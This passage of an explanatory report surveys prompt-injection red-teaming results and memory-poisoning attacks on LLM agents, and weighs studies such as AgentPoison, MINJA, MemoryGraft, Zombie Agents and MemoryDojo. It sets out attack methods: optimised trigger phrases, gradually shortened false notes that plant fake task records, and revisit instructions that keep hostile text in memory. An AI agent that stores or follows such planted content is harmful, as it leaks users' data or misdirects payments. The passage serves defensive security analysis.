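After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. On Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far higher than in the competition because every attack they reran had already worked on at least one model.

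Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the pool that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by developing attacks against a well-defended model, even if the target runs on a weaker one.

The low figure for Opus needs careful interpretation because most attacks in the pool had succeeded against weaker models, including 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A pool consisting mainly of attacks that had succeeded against strong models would have produced higher rates.

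Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with little change. One family of 63 near-identical texts combined a claim that the model was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI suggests that such attacks may exploit a general weakness in how models learn to follow instructions.

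Of 27 broad strategies, planting fake reasoning that looked like the model's own succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models use style to identify who is speaking. The support is only modest, because several other strategies succeeded almost as often, and participants chose which strategies to use and which models to attack.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

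If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this formula to the rates from the competition.

| Model | One try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
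| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Even a low success rate per email can matter when strangers can write to a mailbox all year. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

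Repeated attempts are rarely independent, so the formula usually overstates the danger when an attacker repeats the same attack. In CAISI's experiment, the average success rate for a single attempt was 57%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured rate was 80%. The 57% is an average across easy and hard attacker goals, and repetition adds little when an attack already works nearly every time or hardly ever works.

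When some targets are more vulnerable than others, the average success rate per attempt overstates how often repeated attempts succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. The average is 0.5%, which would imply a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target. The actual chance is about 32%, and it can never exceed 50%, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

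The competition results for Claude Opus 4.5 show this pattern. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack. Only 13 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

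The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn. Participants could revise a failed attack and try again, so later attempts could have a better chance of success. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes rose sharply at about the time participants discovered attacks that worked across many scenarios. The average rate no longer applies to someone who has found such an attack. But if a defender notices the early failures and blocks the sender, the formula again overestimates the risk.

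If an attacker sends one message to many assistants, the expected number of victims is the number of assistants times the success rate p, whether or not the attempts are independent. At 0.5%, a message to 10,000 assistants would hijack 50 on average. If they all run on the same model, though, results may vary widely between messages, with hundreds of victims for one and none for the next.

AI developers publish success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. These rates are the developers' claims about their own products, and readers need to know how many tries each attack had and what type of attacker was used. For its Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack models, which is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks.

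### From a test rate to a real risk

All of these rates assume that an attack takes place. The competition's participants made more than a quarter of a million attempts because they were offered prizes, so that total doesn't indicate how many of the emails an office assistant receives contain an injection. Only records from deployed systems could show that.

A success rate also doesn't measure harm. CAISI's average gave the same weight to a harmless email as to the ransom scheme, which would hurt a firm far more. The damage also depends on what the agent can reach, how soon someone notices the attack and whether they can undo its effects. Benchmarks leave all of this out because their attacks are simulated and cause no real losses.

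It is also hard to predict how well a skilled attacker would do against a live product. A real assistant may have filters, spending limits or a person who approves payments, and an outsider usually can't see its instructions or the conversation. But a criminal can spend months on one valuable target, buy a copy of the product to practise on, and combine several messages, whereas the competition allowed one planted text and one turn.

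Most of these tests also cover only part of the problem. The attacks in AgentDojo and InjecAgent mainly give the agent a separate task, so they reveal little about task tampering. Attacks that plant something in one session and use it in another are even harder to assess. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tested them.

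## How does memory poisoning work?

Chu's survey found no benchmark for attacks that span several sessions, but *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) each present one. Both benchmarks follow the planted content step by step, which shows where an attack can fail.

### What an agent stores

Agents keep several kinds of memory. The examples in the last column are what an attacker might plant in the office assistant.

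| Kind of memory | What it holds | Poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Preferences, policies and details about people or firms | A false bank account number for a supplier |
| Task records | Past requests and the steps the agent took | A record of a payment that "worked" without a check against the supplier register |
| Document store | Passages that the agent saves and can search | A saved copy of a fake guide to payment rules |
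| Summaries | Condensed versions of long sessions | A false statement that the accountant has approved all of one supplier's invoices |
| Instruction files | Steps to follow for a type of task | An extra step that copies each invoice to an outsider |

An agent may save a fact because somebody told it to, or because its system prompt contains a standing instruction to save anything relevant. Standing instructions are often vague. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that presents a hostile website as the normal place to re-enter a password. The guide contains no instruction to save anything, but the agent may store the claim as useful information about the network.

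Task records are different because the agent uses them as worked examples. When a request comes in, the software finds the most similar past requests and puts them in the context window, along with the steps the agent took. The model tends to copy those steps, so a false record can change how the agent works without containing an instruction.

When a session fills the context window, some agents have the model summarize it and save the summary, which is known as compaction. The summary mixes text from the user with text from emails and web pages, usually without noting the source of each part. The model also tends to keep points that come up repeatedly, so an attacker can repeat a claim to make it more likely to stay in the summary. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens by making a document long enough to fill the window.

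Some agents also write their own instruction files. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can turn a completed task into a "skill", a file of steps for similar tasks. According to Dash and colleagues, nothing checks the file's content before Hermes saves it. Hermes later revises its skills and treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed. A harmful step that causes no errors can therefore survive the revisions, and later steps may come to depend on it.

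Agents also differ in how they read their memory. Hermes loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw, the other agent that Dash and colleagues tested, reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Many other agents search their memory automatically for each request. The search usually relies on an embedder, a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then fetches the few records whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

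### Writing and reading in symbols

MemoryDojo describes all these designs with two equations. The first covers writing, which happens at the end of each session:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here t is the session number, M_{t−1} is everything in memory before that session, and M_t is everything in memory after it. τ_t (tau) is the full record of the session: the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the final reply. U is the update process, which might extract facts, write a summary, merge old notes or do several of these.

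The second equation covers reading, which happens before the agent starts work:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

The user's request in session t is x_t, and ρ (rho) is whatever method the system uses to find relevant memories. This method returns c_t, the remembered text that the software adds to the context window along with the request.

Suppose the office assistant starts with an empty memory and reads the false notice about a supplier's bank account in session 1. The notice is part of τ_1, so the update process can put the false number into M_1. The number can't affect session 1 through memory, because the assistant has already read from memory for that session. It can first come back in session 2, through c_2, and can keep coming back as long as it stays in memory.

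The attacker controls only one tool result in one session, but the agent's normal operation can then spread the attack. If the agent acts on a poisoned memory in session 5, the record of that session, τ_5, includes the action, and the update process may store it as a new memory. Yang and colleagues call this "propagation" and call the survival of the original entry "persistence". They found both in all five memory systems they tested.

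Their main example is an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

### Three conditions for success

For a poisoned memory to cause harm in a later session, the agent has to store the content, retrieve it in that session and act on it. Let s be the probability that the agent stores the content. Let r be the probability that a later session retrieves the content if the agent has stored it, and a the probability that the agent acts on it after retrieving it. The probability of harm in one later session is then:

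s × r × a

This multiplication doesn't assume that the three steps are independent, because each probability already takes the previous step as given.

Over several sessions, the agent has to store the content only once, but it gets a new chance to retrieve it and act on it each time. If the sessions are independent once the content is in memory, the probability of harm in at least one of k sessions is:

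s × [1 − (1 − r × a)^k]

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the office assistant has a 90% chance of storing the false account number. Each time the accountant asks it to pay that supplier, it has a 30% chance of retrieving the number and, if it does, a 50% chance of using it.

- For one payment, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5%.
- For ten payments, it is 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.15)^10], or about 72%.
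- However many payments there are, it can't exceed 90%, because there is a 10% chance that the assistant never stored the number.

As with repeated injection attempts, the formula can overstate the risk if the sessions are not independent. The accountant may word her requests similarly each time, so the search may keep returning the same records. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that every payment request retrieves the poisoned record and a 70% chance that none does. The probability for one payment is still 13.5%, but for ten it is only about 27%. The chances may also change over time. New genuine records can push the poisoned one out of the search results, while propagation can add more copies of it.

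Published success rates can refer to different steps in this chain. For example, both benchmarks report a "retrieval success rate" but define it differently. MemoryDojo counts how often later sessions retrieve the planted content, including sessions in runs where the agent never stored it. Dash and colleagues include only cases where the agent stored the content and count how often it then affects the agent's response, so their figure combines retrieval and action.

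The main attack designs differ in how much access the attacker needs. With less access, the attacker must rely more on the agent to complete the three steps.

### An attacker who can write to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add a few records directly to the agent's memory. This could happen if an outside company hosts the memory or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit. The records are then certain to be stored, so the attack focuses on getting the agent to retrieve them and act on them.

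The attack relies on a trigger, a short phrase that the attacker includes in each poisoned record. When a request to the agent contains the phrase, the search should return poisoned records. Otherwise, the agent should work normally, which makes the attack hard to notice. However, the request must contain the phrase, so the attacker needs to use the agent directly or influence what its users type.

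An ordinary phrase would not do this reliably, so Chen and colleagues use a program that starts from a phrase related to the agent's job and improves it by swapping one token at a time. The program tries to minimise

L_uni + λ × L_cpt

L_uni gets smaller as the embedder places requests with the trigger further from ordinary requests, and L_cpt gets smaller as it places them closer to one another. λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two. The program also favours phrases that read naturally and make the model likely to take the attacker's chosen action. The final phrase moves any request that contains it into a region where the nearest records are nearly all poisoned.

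This search requires access to the embedder, but phrases developed for one embedder often worked on others. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents.

| Agent's job | Records in the store | Poisoned records | Trigger length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 past driving situations | 20 | 6 tokens |
| Answering questions | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | 5 tokens |
| Searching health records | 700 past tasks | 2 | 2 tokens |

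The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, both now old. On average, 81.2% of requests with the trigger retrieved only poisoned records. When that happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all test cases. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the rate of final harm. Even the rate of final harm may be overstated. One Llama 3 version of the health records agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases with full retrieval, but the paper reports final harm in 68.9% of all cases. That agent answered only about a third of ordinary requests correctly without an attack, so some of the recorded harm may have been ordinary error.

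### An attacker who can only ask questions

Most attackers can't edit an agent's memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user may be able to get the agent to poison its own memory. The paper's attack, MINJA, works on agents that keep a single memory for all users and reuse past tasks as examples.

Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. The attack works as follows:

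1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a note falsely claiming that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it at the start of its reasoning and looks up patient B. It then saves the question and its reasoning as a task record.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The search returns the earlier poisoned records as examples, so the agent needs less prompting to reason in the same way.
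4. The attacker keeps shortening the note until nothing is left of it. The memory now holds a normal question about patient A, followed by reasoning that leads to patient B.
5. When another user asks about patient A, the search returns this record and the agent copies its reasoning.

The gradual shortening matters because the search compares questions. A question with a long, odd note attached would look less like the victim's, so the search would be less likely to return it.

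Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a health records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. Each row in the table averages nine pairs of victim and target, such as two patients or two products. "Injection" is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. "Attack success" is the same measure for later questions about the victim that contain no note.

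| Agent and task | Model | Injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, swapping patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, swapping medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, swapping products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, swapping products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

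Overall, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time, and the attack, counting retrieval and action together, succeeded 76.8% of the time. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed for the health and shopping agents but fell by ten percentage points for the question-answering agent.

These tests gave the attacker two large advantages, the first of which was shared memory. If each user has a separate memory, then by asking questions, an attacker can poison only their own, unless they break into someone else's account. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, but Dash and colleagues leave it out of their threat model because they consider it a stronger assumption about the attacker.

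The second advantage was a nearly empty memory. The health agent started with four records and the others with none. For each pair, the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. They submitted each attack question several times, shortening the notes each time, so the poisoned records may have outnumbered the genuine ones. In the patient-swapping task, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 reduced attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% for the three pairs they checked. The effect was much smaller for medications and shopping. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) later re-tested the attack and reports that success against GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 6.67% when the memory already held relevant genuine records.

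### An attacker who supplies a document

An attacker may not need an account if the agent reads files the attacker wrote. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant false records of success through a document that looks like ordinary project notes. When the agent reads the document, it runs a block of code in it that creates the task records and saves them where later sessions will look for past experience.

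Most of these records contain good advice, which makes the collection look normal. The rest describe dangerous shortcuts, such as skipping a check or uploading data to an outside site, and present them as safe methods that have already worked. The attack needs no trigger because the attacker words the false records like common requests. When a user asks for help with a routine task, the agent may first read a record that shows an unsafe way to do it.

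Srivastava and He tested this on Data Interpreter, a data analysis agent from the MetaGPT project, running on GPT-4o. The document created 110 records, 10 of them poisoned. The agent searched the records by shared words and by similar meaning and used the results of both searches, so a poisoned record had two chances to be retrieved. Across 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, about five times the poisoned records' 9% share of the store.

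That is good evidence that a few well-worded records can crowd out many others in a search. But the reported results measure only retrieval, so they don't show that the agent followed those records or support the paper's conclusion that it adopted unsafe shortcuts. The researchers also wrote the 12 requests and all 110 records. An agent with thousands of records from its own work might retrieve the poisoned ones less often.

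The attack also requires an agent that runs code from documents it is given. An attacker who can get code to run could often do serious damage immediately, for example by stealing files. Poisoning the memory also lets them affect later tasks and other users, but running code from documents is a more serious security problem than the vulnerable memory.

### An attacker who publishes a web page

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker has the least access. The attacker publishes a web page and waits for an agent to read it while doing an ordinary task. The attacker can't see the agent's memory, use its account or run code through a document. The attack therefore depends on the page's content causing the agent to store it in memory and keep it there.

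How an injection stays in memory depends on the type of memory. Some agents keep a sliding window of recent history and drop the oldest text as new text arrives, so a normal injection eventually disappears. The Zombie Agents attack includes an instruction to revisit the attacker's page during every task. Each visit adds the hostile text to memory again, so it never becomes old enough to be dropped. This method presumably stops working if someone takes the page down or blocks the agent from visiting it.

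An agent with a searchable memory keeps old records but may never retrieve them. For instance, a record from a shopping task is unlikely to match a request about flights. The attacker therefore surrounds the hostile instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that the record matches a wide range of requests.

The researchers tested both versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. They first gave the agent tasks that led it to the malicious page, and then 20 unrelated tasks. In the sliding-window test, three rounds of exposure were enough to keep the hostile text in memory throughout, while ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled. The searchable memory had 3,000 entries and came to hold about 240 copies of the hostile text, which made up about 23 of every 50 records the agent retrieved.

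However, the searchable-memory test used 300 rounds of exposure to a malicious page, so it provides little evidence about an agent that reads the page once. Few attackers could count on 300 visits, although a page on a site that the agent uses every day might get them.

How the agent stored its history also strongly affected the attack's success. The agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of the later tasks when it saved the raw text, about 12% when it saved its own reflections on each task, and between 3% and 15% when it saved only refined lessons. Rewriting seems to remove many hostile instructions along with other clutter. It may offer less protection against a false fact, such as a new bank account number, because a good summary would probably keep that kind of detail.

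### How memory poisoning differs from related attacks

Memory poisoning often begins with an indirect prompt injection. An ordinary injection works only while its text is in the context window, so the agent has to read it at a time when it also has the right tool and access to something worth stealing. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write to the agent's memory, after which the attacker can wait for a suitable task. That task may come in a later session with a different user who never saw the email or page that carried the injection.

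The drawback for the attacker is that more steps can fail. In the illustration above, the assistant has a 50% chance of acting on the false number once it is in the context window. If the same chance applied when the assistant first read the email, an immediate attack would succeed 50% of the time, compared with 13.5% for memory poisoning with a single later session. Memory poisoning would need five later sessions to reach 50%.

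A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Poisoning the training data changes those weights and affects everyone who uses the resulting model. Memory poisoning changes only what the model reads. It affects only the agents that use the poisoned memory, and the operator can repair the damage without retraining the model. The repair may still be difficult, because deleting the original entry doesn't remove any copies the agent has made since.

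**Poisoning of a document library.** Some agents search a collection of documents but never add to it. An attacker has to change the collection itself, for example by editing a public wiki that the collection draws on. Srivastava and He describe an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which a handful of false texts led a model to give the attacker's chosen answer with success rates approaching 90%. But the agent can't spread the poison, because nothing it reads or does changes the library.

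One of the three AgentPoison tests is closer to this kind of attack, because the question-answering agent searched a collection of Wikipedia passages. The boundary with memory poisoning depends on whether the agent can write to the collection it searches. If a research assistant saves web pages to the library it searches, anyone who can publish a web page may be able to poison that library.

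## Does memory poisoning survive realistic conditions?

Memory poisoning can still work when the memory already holds genuine records, when software rewrites everything before saving it, and when the attacker can only send an email. Its success rate ranged from zero to 100% across six studies from 2026. Early tests strongly favored the attacker. MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false task records by asking questions, was tested on nearly empty memories, and AgentPoison's attacker could write to the memory directly.

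### Competition from genuine records

Sunil and colleagues re-tested MINJA on an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker wanted questions about one patient's last stay in intensive care to return a different patient's data. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the false note and, for each, asked the agent two attack questions. Before answering a question, the agent retrieved the three past records closest to it in wording, measured by the number of single-character edits.

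When the agent's memory was empty, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers then put six genuine records into the memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the number of attack questions to four made no significant difference, probably because a poisoned record contains both patients' numbers, so its wording matches a plain question about one of them less closely.

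Retrieving more records undid much of this protection. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack worked 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. With six genuine records and four attack questions, a search for ten records would return more or less everything in the memory.

Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very hard to carry out in a real hospital system with millions of records. That inference goes well beyond what an experiment with one pair of patients, one question and six records can show. The size of the memory may matter less than whether it holds genuine records on the same subject. For example, a supplier with years of paid invoices in an office assistant's notes might be fairly safe from a false record. A supplier the firm started using last week would not have that protection, however many notes the assistant has on other suppliers.

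### Memories that rewrite what they save

MINJA and AgentPoison assume that the agent saves text more or less as it arrives. Many memory systems instead have a language model pick out what seems important and reword it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these systems: A-Mem, which turns conversations into linked notes, and LangMem and Mem0, which extract separate facts. They built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, gave each 2,000 genuine memories, and compared the older attacks with a new one of their own. They adapted AgentPoison so that its attacker also had to work through conversation.

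The table gives the share of attacked test questions that the agent answered as the attacker wanted. Each range covers the three agents.

| Memory | MINJA | AgentPoison, adapted | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 6–45% | 43–72% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 11–26% | 6–31% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 1–3% | 0–2% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 3–14% | 0–2% | 91–95% |

Memory software that rewrites what it stores weakens the older attacks. AgentPoison relies on a trigger phrase unrelated to the false content beside it, so the software may drop the phrase as noise, reword it, or store the two as separate facts. MINJA plants a chain of reasoning, and the software may keep only some of the steps.

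The new attack is designed to withstand this. It joins the trigger and the false content in one statement that makes sense only as a whole, so the software tends to keep them together. It also makes the trigger look like a name, because models usually keep names unchanged when they reword a text. An automated search, much like AgentPoison's, finds a trigger that reliably retrieves the poisoned memory. Without the joining statement, the attack on Mem0 failed completely.

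A single poisoned memory was enough for the attack to work. The search still found it more than 95% of the time as the number of genuine memories grew from 1,000 to 7,000, and the attack worked at least 90% of the time after 40 rounds of ordinary conversation in which the software merged, updated or deleted memories. So a large memory does not protect an agent if the attacker can design a record that no genuine memory competes with in the search.

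All of these rates, including the 95%, apply only to questions that contain the trigger. The attacker therefore has to get the trigger into the victim's later conversation, for example by hiding it in a document the victim will ask the agent to read.

Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on Hermes, an open-source agent that writes its own instruction files. Through the normal chat window, they told it that the user preferred a certain harmful medical recommendation, then asked medical questions in a new session. The attack worked every time with three of the seven models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. An agent is supposed to remember its user's stated preferences, so the high rates are mainly a concern where several people share one memory or where an attacker has taken over someone's account.

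### Poisoning by email or document

An attacker who cannot talk to the agent has to put the false information in something it will read. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), the attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation to an office agent that handles both. In one example, the message gives a false new address for a colleague, so that the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

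The researchers adapted five memory agents to this job and ran each on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent first built up a memory from a simulated working week. They then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, using messages that mostly stated false facts or made polite requests.

On average, the agents stored the false content 98% of the time, mainly because most of them save whatever comes in. Only Mem0 and an agent called ExpeL, which both transform the text before saving it, stored it less than 100% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, a later request retrieved the poisoned memory 94% of the time on average.

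The agents acted on the false content about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues describe this as the rate after retrieval, in which case the share of all attacks that succeeded would be somewhat lower. ExpeL was the most resistant, acting on the false content 28% to 63% of the time depending on the model. It stores past tasks as examples, which the model seems to give less weight than stored facts. But an ordinary prompt injection from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, hijacked ExpeL 92% of the time, while it almost never hijacked most of the other agents. A memory design that resists one of these attacks may be vulnerable to the other.

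The agents stored the AgentDojo text about as often as the purpose-built messages, but it influenced later sessions at most 17% of the time. Its wording had little in common with later requests, so the agents rarely retrieved it. The purpose-built messages had a large advantage in retrieval because an attacker can rewrite a message until it closely resembles a type of request the user is likely to make, and the test then used a request of that type.

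### False memories that lie dormant

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker similar access but tested larger models. A user asks an assistant about a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code, that contains text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The false memory has no effect until a new conversation makes it relevant.

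One language model proposed wordings for the text and another criticised the ones that failed, which produced a template that worked with many documents and many false memories. The researchers tried 500 memories meant to change what the assistant says, such as a preference for a certain brand, and 200 meant to change what it does with its tools, such as where it uploads files.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the assistant itself chose to save the false memory.

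| Model | Memories that change what it says | Memories that change what it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

The automated search for wording made a large difference for some models. A simpler attack that disguised the false memory as a user review worked about 4% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude, but 79% of the time on DeepSeek.

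Next, the researchers put false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations. A separate model that selects relevant memories retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when a request was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the request was unrelated. Once retrieved, the false memory led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of related tasks that used tools. The paper's introduction gives this range as a retrieval rate, but the results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.

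The success rate for the whole chain, from document to harm, ranged from 41% to 74% for conversations and from 3% to 66% for tool use on related requests, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%. Users are still at risk, because an attacker who plants a false bank account number only needs it to come up when somebody makes a payment.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so this confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't show how often a new attack would work. The study also covers only one later conversation at a time, so it doesn't show how long a false memory stays active.

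### One poisoned result, many later tasks

MemoryDojo, a benchmark from Yang and colleagues, tracks a memory through up to 60 sessions. The researchers plant a request for behaviour the user doesn't want, normally in the first session, and check every later task for that behaviour.

They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with five memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 also appear in the studies above. Letta keeps a small core of memory always in the model's context, Graphiti stores a network of facts about people and things, and Memora links short facts to the original conversations. The first two result columns in the table cover runs with only one kind of task, such as banking. Another model had improved the "tuned" text for each memory system by trial and error. The last two columns cover runs with mixed tasks, in which the agent's memory already held about 48 genuine conversations.

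| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Later tasks affected, full memory | Runs affected at least once, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The last two columns give very different rates for the same runs. With Memora, the poison affected only one in 19 later tasks, but a run averaged about 22 tasks, so nearly half of the runs went wrong at least once. The share of runs is the more useful measure for a firm that worries about even a single fraudulent payment.

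Part of the drop under "full memory" comes from mixing different kinds of tasks, since text about bank payments has little bearing on a travel booking. Much of the rest comes from adding the genuine conversations, which cut the share of later tasks in which Letta retrieved the poison from 56% to 8%, and lowered it by more than 30 percentage points for A-Mem and Memora. The extra records pushed the poison out of the search results, but when A-Mem or Memora did retrieve it, the agent acted on it about as often as before.

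The poison also weakened over time in four of the five systems, affecting fewer tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. In Letta, without the earlier conversations, it kept affecting about 15% of tasks, presumably because it had reached the core memory that Letta always loads.

These results also show that testing only one session can be misleading. The plain text did more damage in the session where the agent first read it than in later ones, but the tuned text did more damage in later sessions in all five systems. With Mem0, the tuned text succeeded in about 10% of first sessions, compared with 21% for the plain text, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that tuning had weakened the attack. The tuned text then affected 21% of later tasks.

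### Stored but not acted on

Storing false content and acting on it are largely separate failures. In the hospital test by Sunil and colleagues, Llama accepted over 99% of the false notes when the memory held genuine records, yet it never returned the wrong patient's data. Letta stored the poison in 96% of runs with a full memory, but the poison affected no later task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, saved only 6.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions, but it followed such memories in 60% of related tasks when the researchers placed them in its context. Inspecting stored memories would therefore overstate the danger to the first two systems, while testing only what Claude saves would miss its vulnerability to poison that arrives by another route, such as a second agent that writes to the same memory.

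Checking each memory as the agent saves it can also miss records that become harmful only in combination or after a later event. Yang and colleagues cite this finding from another paper called *MemPoison*, by Gao and colleagues. For example, an office assistant might save one note that it may pay small invoices without asking, and another that a certain supplier splits large orders into many small invoices. Each looks like ordinary office information, but together they would let a large payment through without approval.

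### Useful memory and safe memory

Memory poisoning depends on the same two steps that make an agent's memory useful: saving information and retrieving it later. Dash and colleagues compared two agents that handle these steps differently. Hermes saves freely and always loads what it has saved, while OpenClaw saves more cautiously and checks its memory only when the model runs a search. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and faced attacks drawn from a set of 3,240 cases in which the poison came from outside content such as files, emails and web pages.

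Hermes stored the false content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once stored, it influenced a related later request 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The gap in storage was widest for plausible false facts that contained no instruction, which Hermes stored 65% of the time and OpenClaw 8%.

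Dash and colleagues conclude that agents designed to write and retrieve memories freely, in order to do better on long tasks, are proportionally easier to poison. They didn't measure how much more useful the freer memory was, so their evidence covers only half of this claim. The two agents they compared also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of memory.

After each run with a full memory, MemoryDojo tested the agent with a question about the genuine conversations. Agents using A-Mem and Memora answered correctly most often, 77% and 75% of the time, but the poison also affected the most later tasks in those two systems. This makes sense, because a search that is good at finding old conversations will also be good at finding poisoned ones. Graphiti partly breaks this pattern. It came third, at 70%, and agents using it completed more of their tasks than agents using any other system,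 yet it had the second-lowest rate of harm. Graphiti's search returns short facts instead of the full text of past sessions, so a planted instruction can be stored without reaching the model.

There is therefore a trade-off between keeping memory clean and keeping it useful, but its size depends on the design. A filter that Sunil and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini kept the memory clean by refusing all 23 entries it considered, which left the agent with no memory. The strictest saving rules in the study by Torres and colleagues had a much smaller effect, lowering one measure of A-Mem's answers by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the attackers in that test did not adapt to the rules.

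### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main results, roughly from the most attacker access to the least. "Planted" is the share of attempts in which the agent accepted or stored the false content.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Planted | Harm later | Which later requests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
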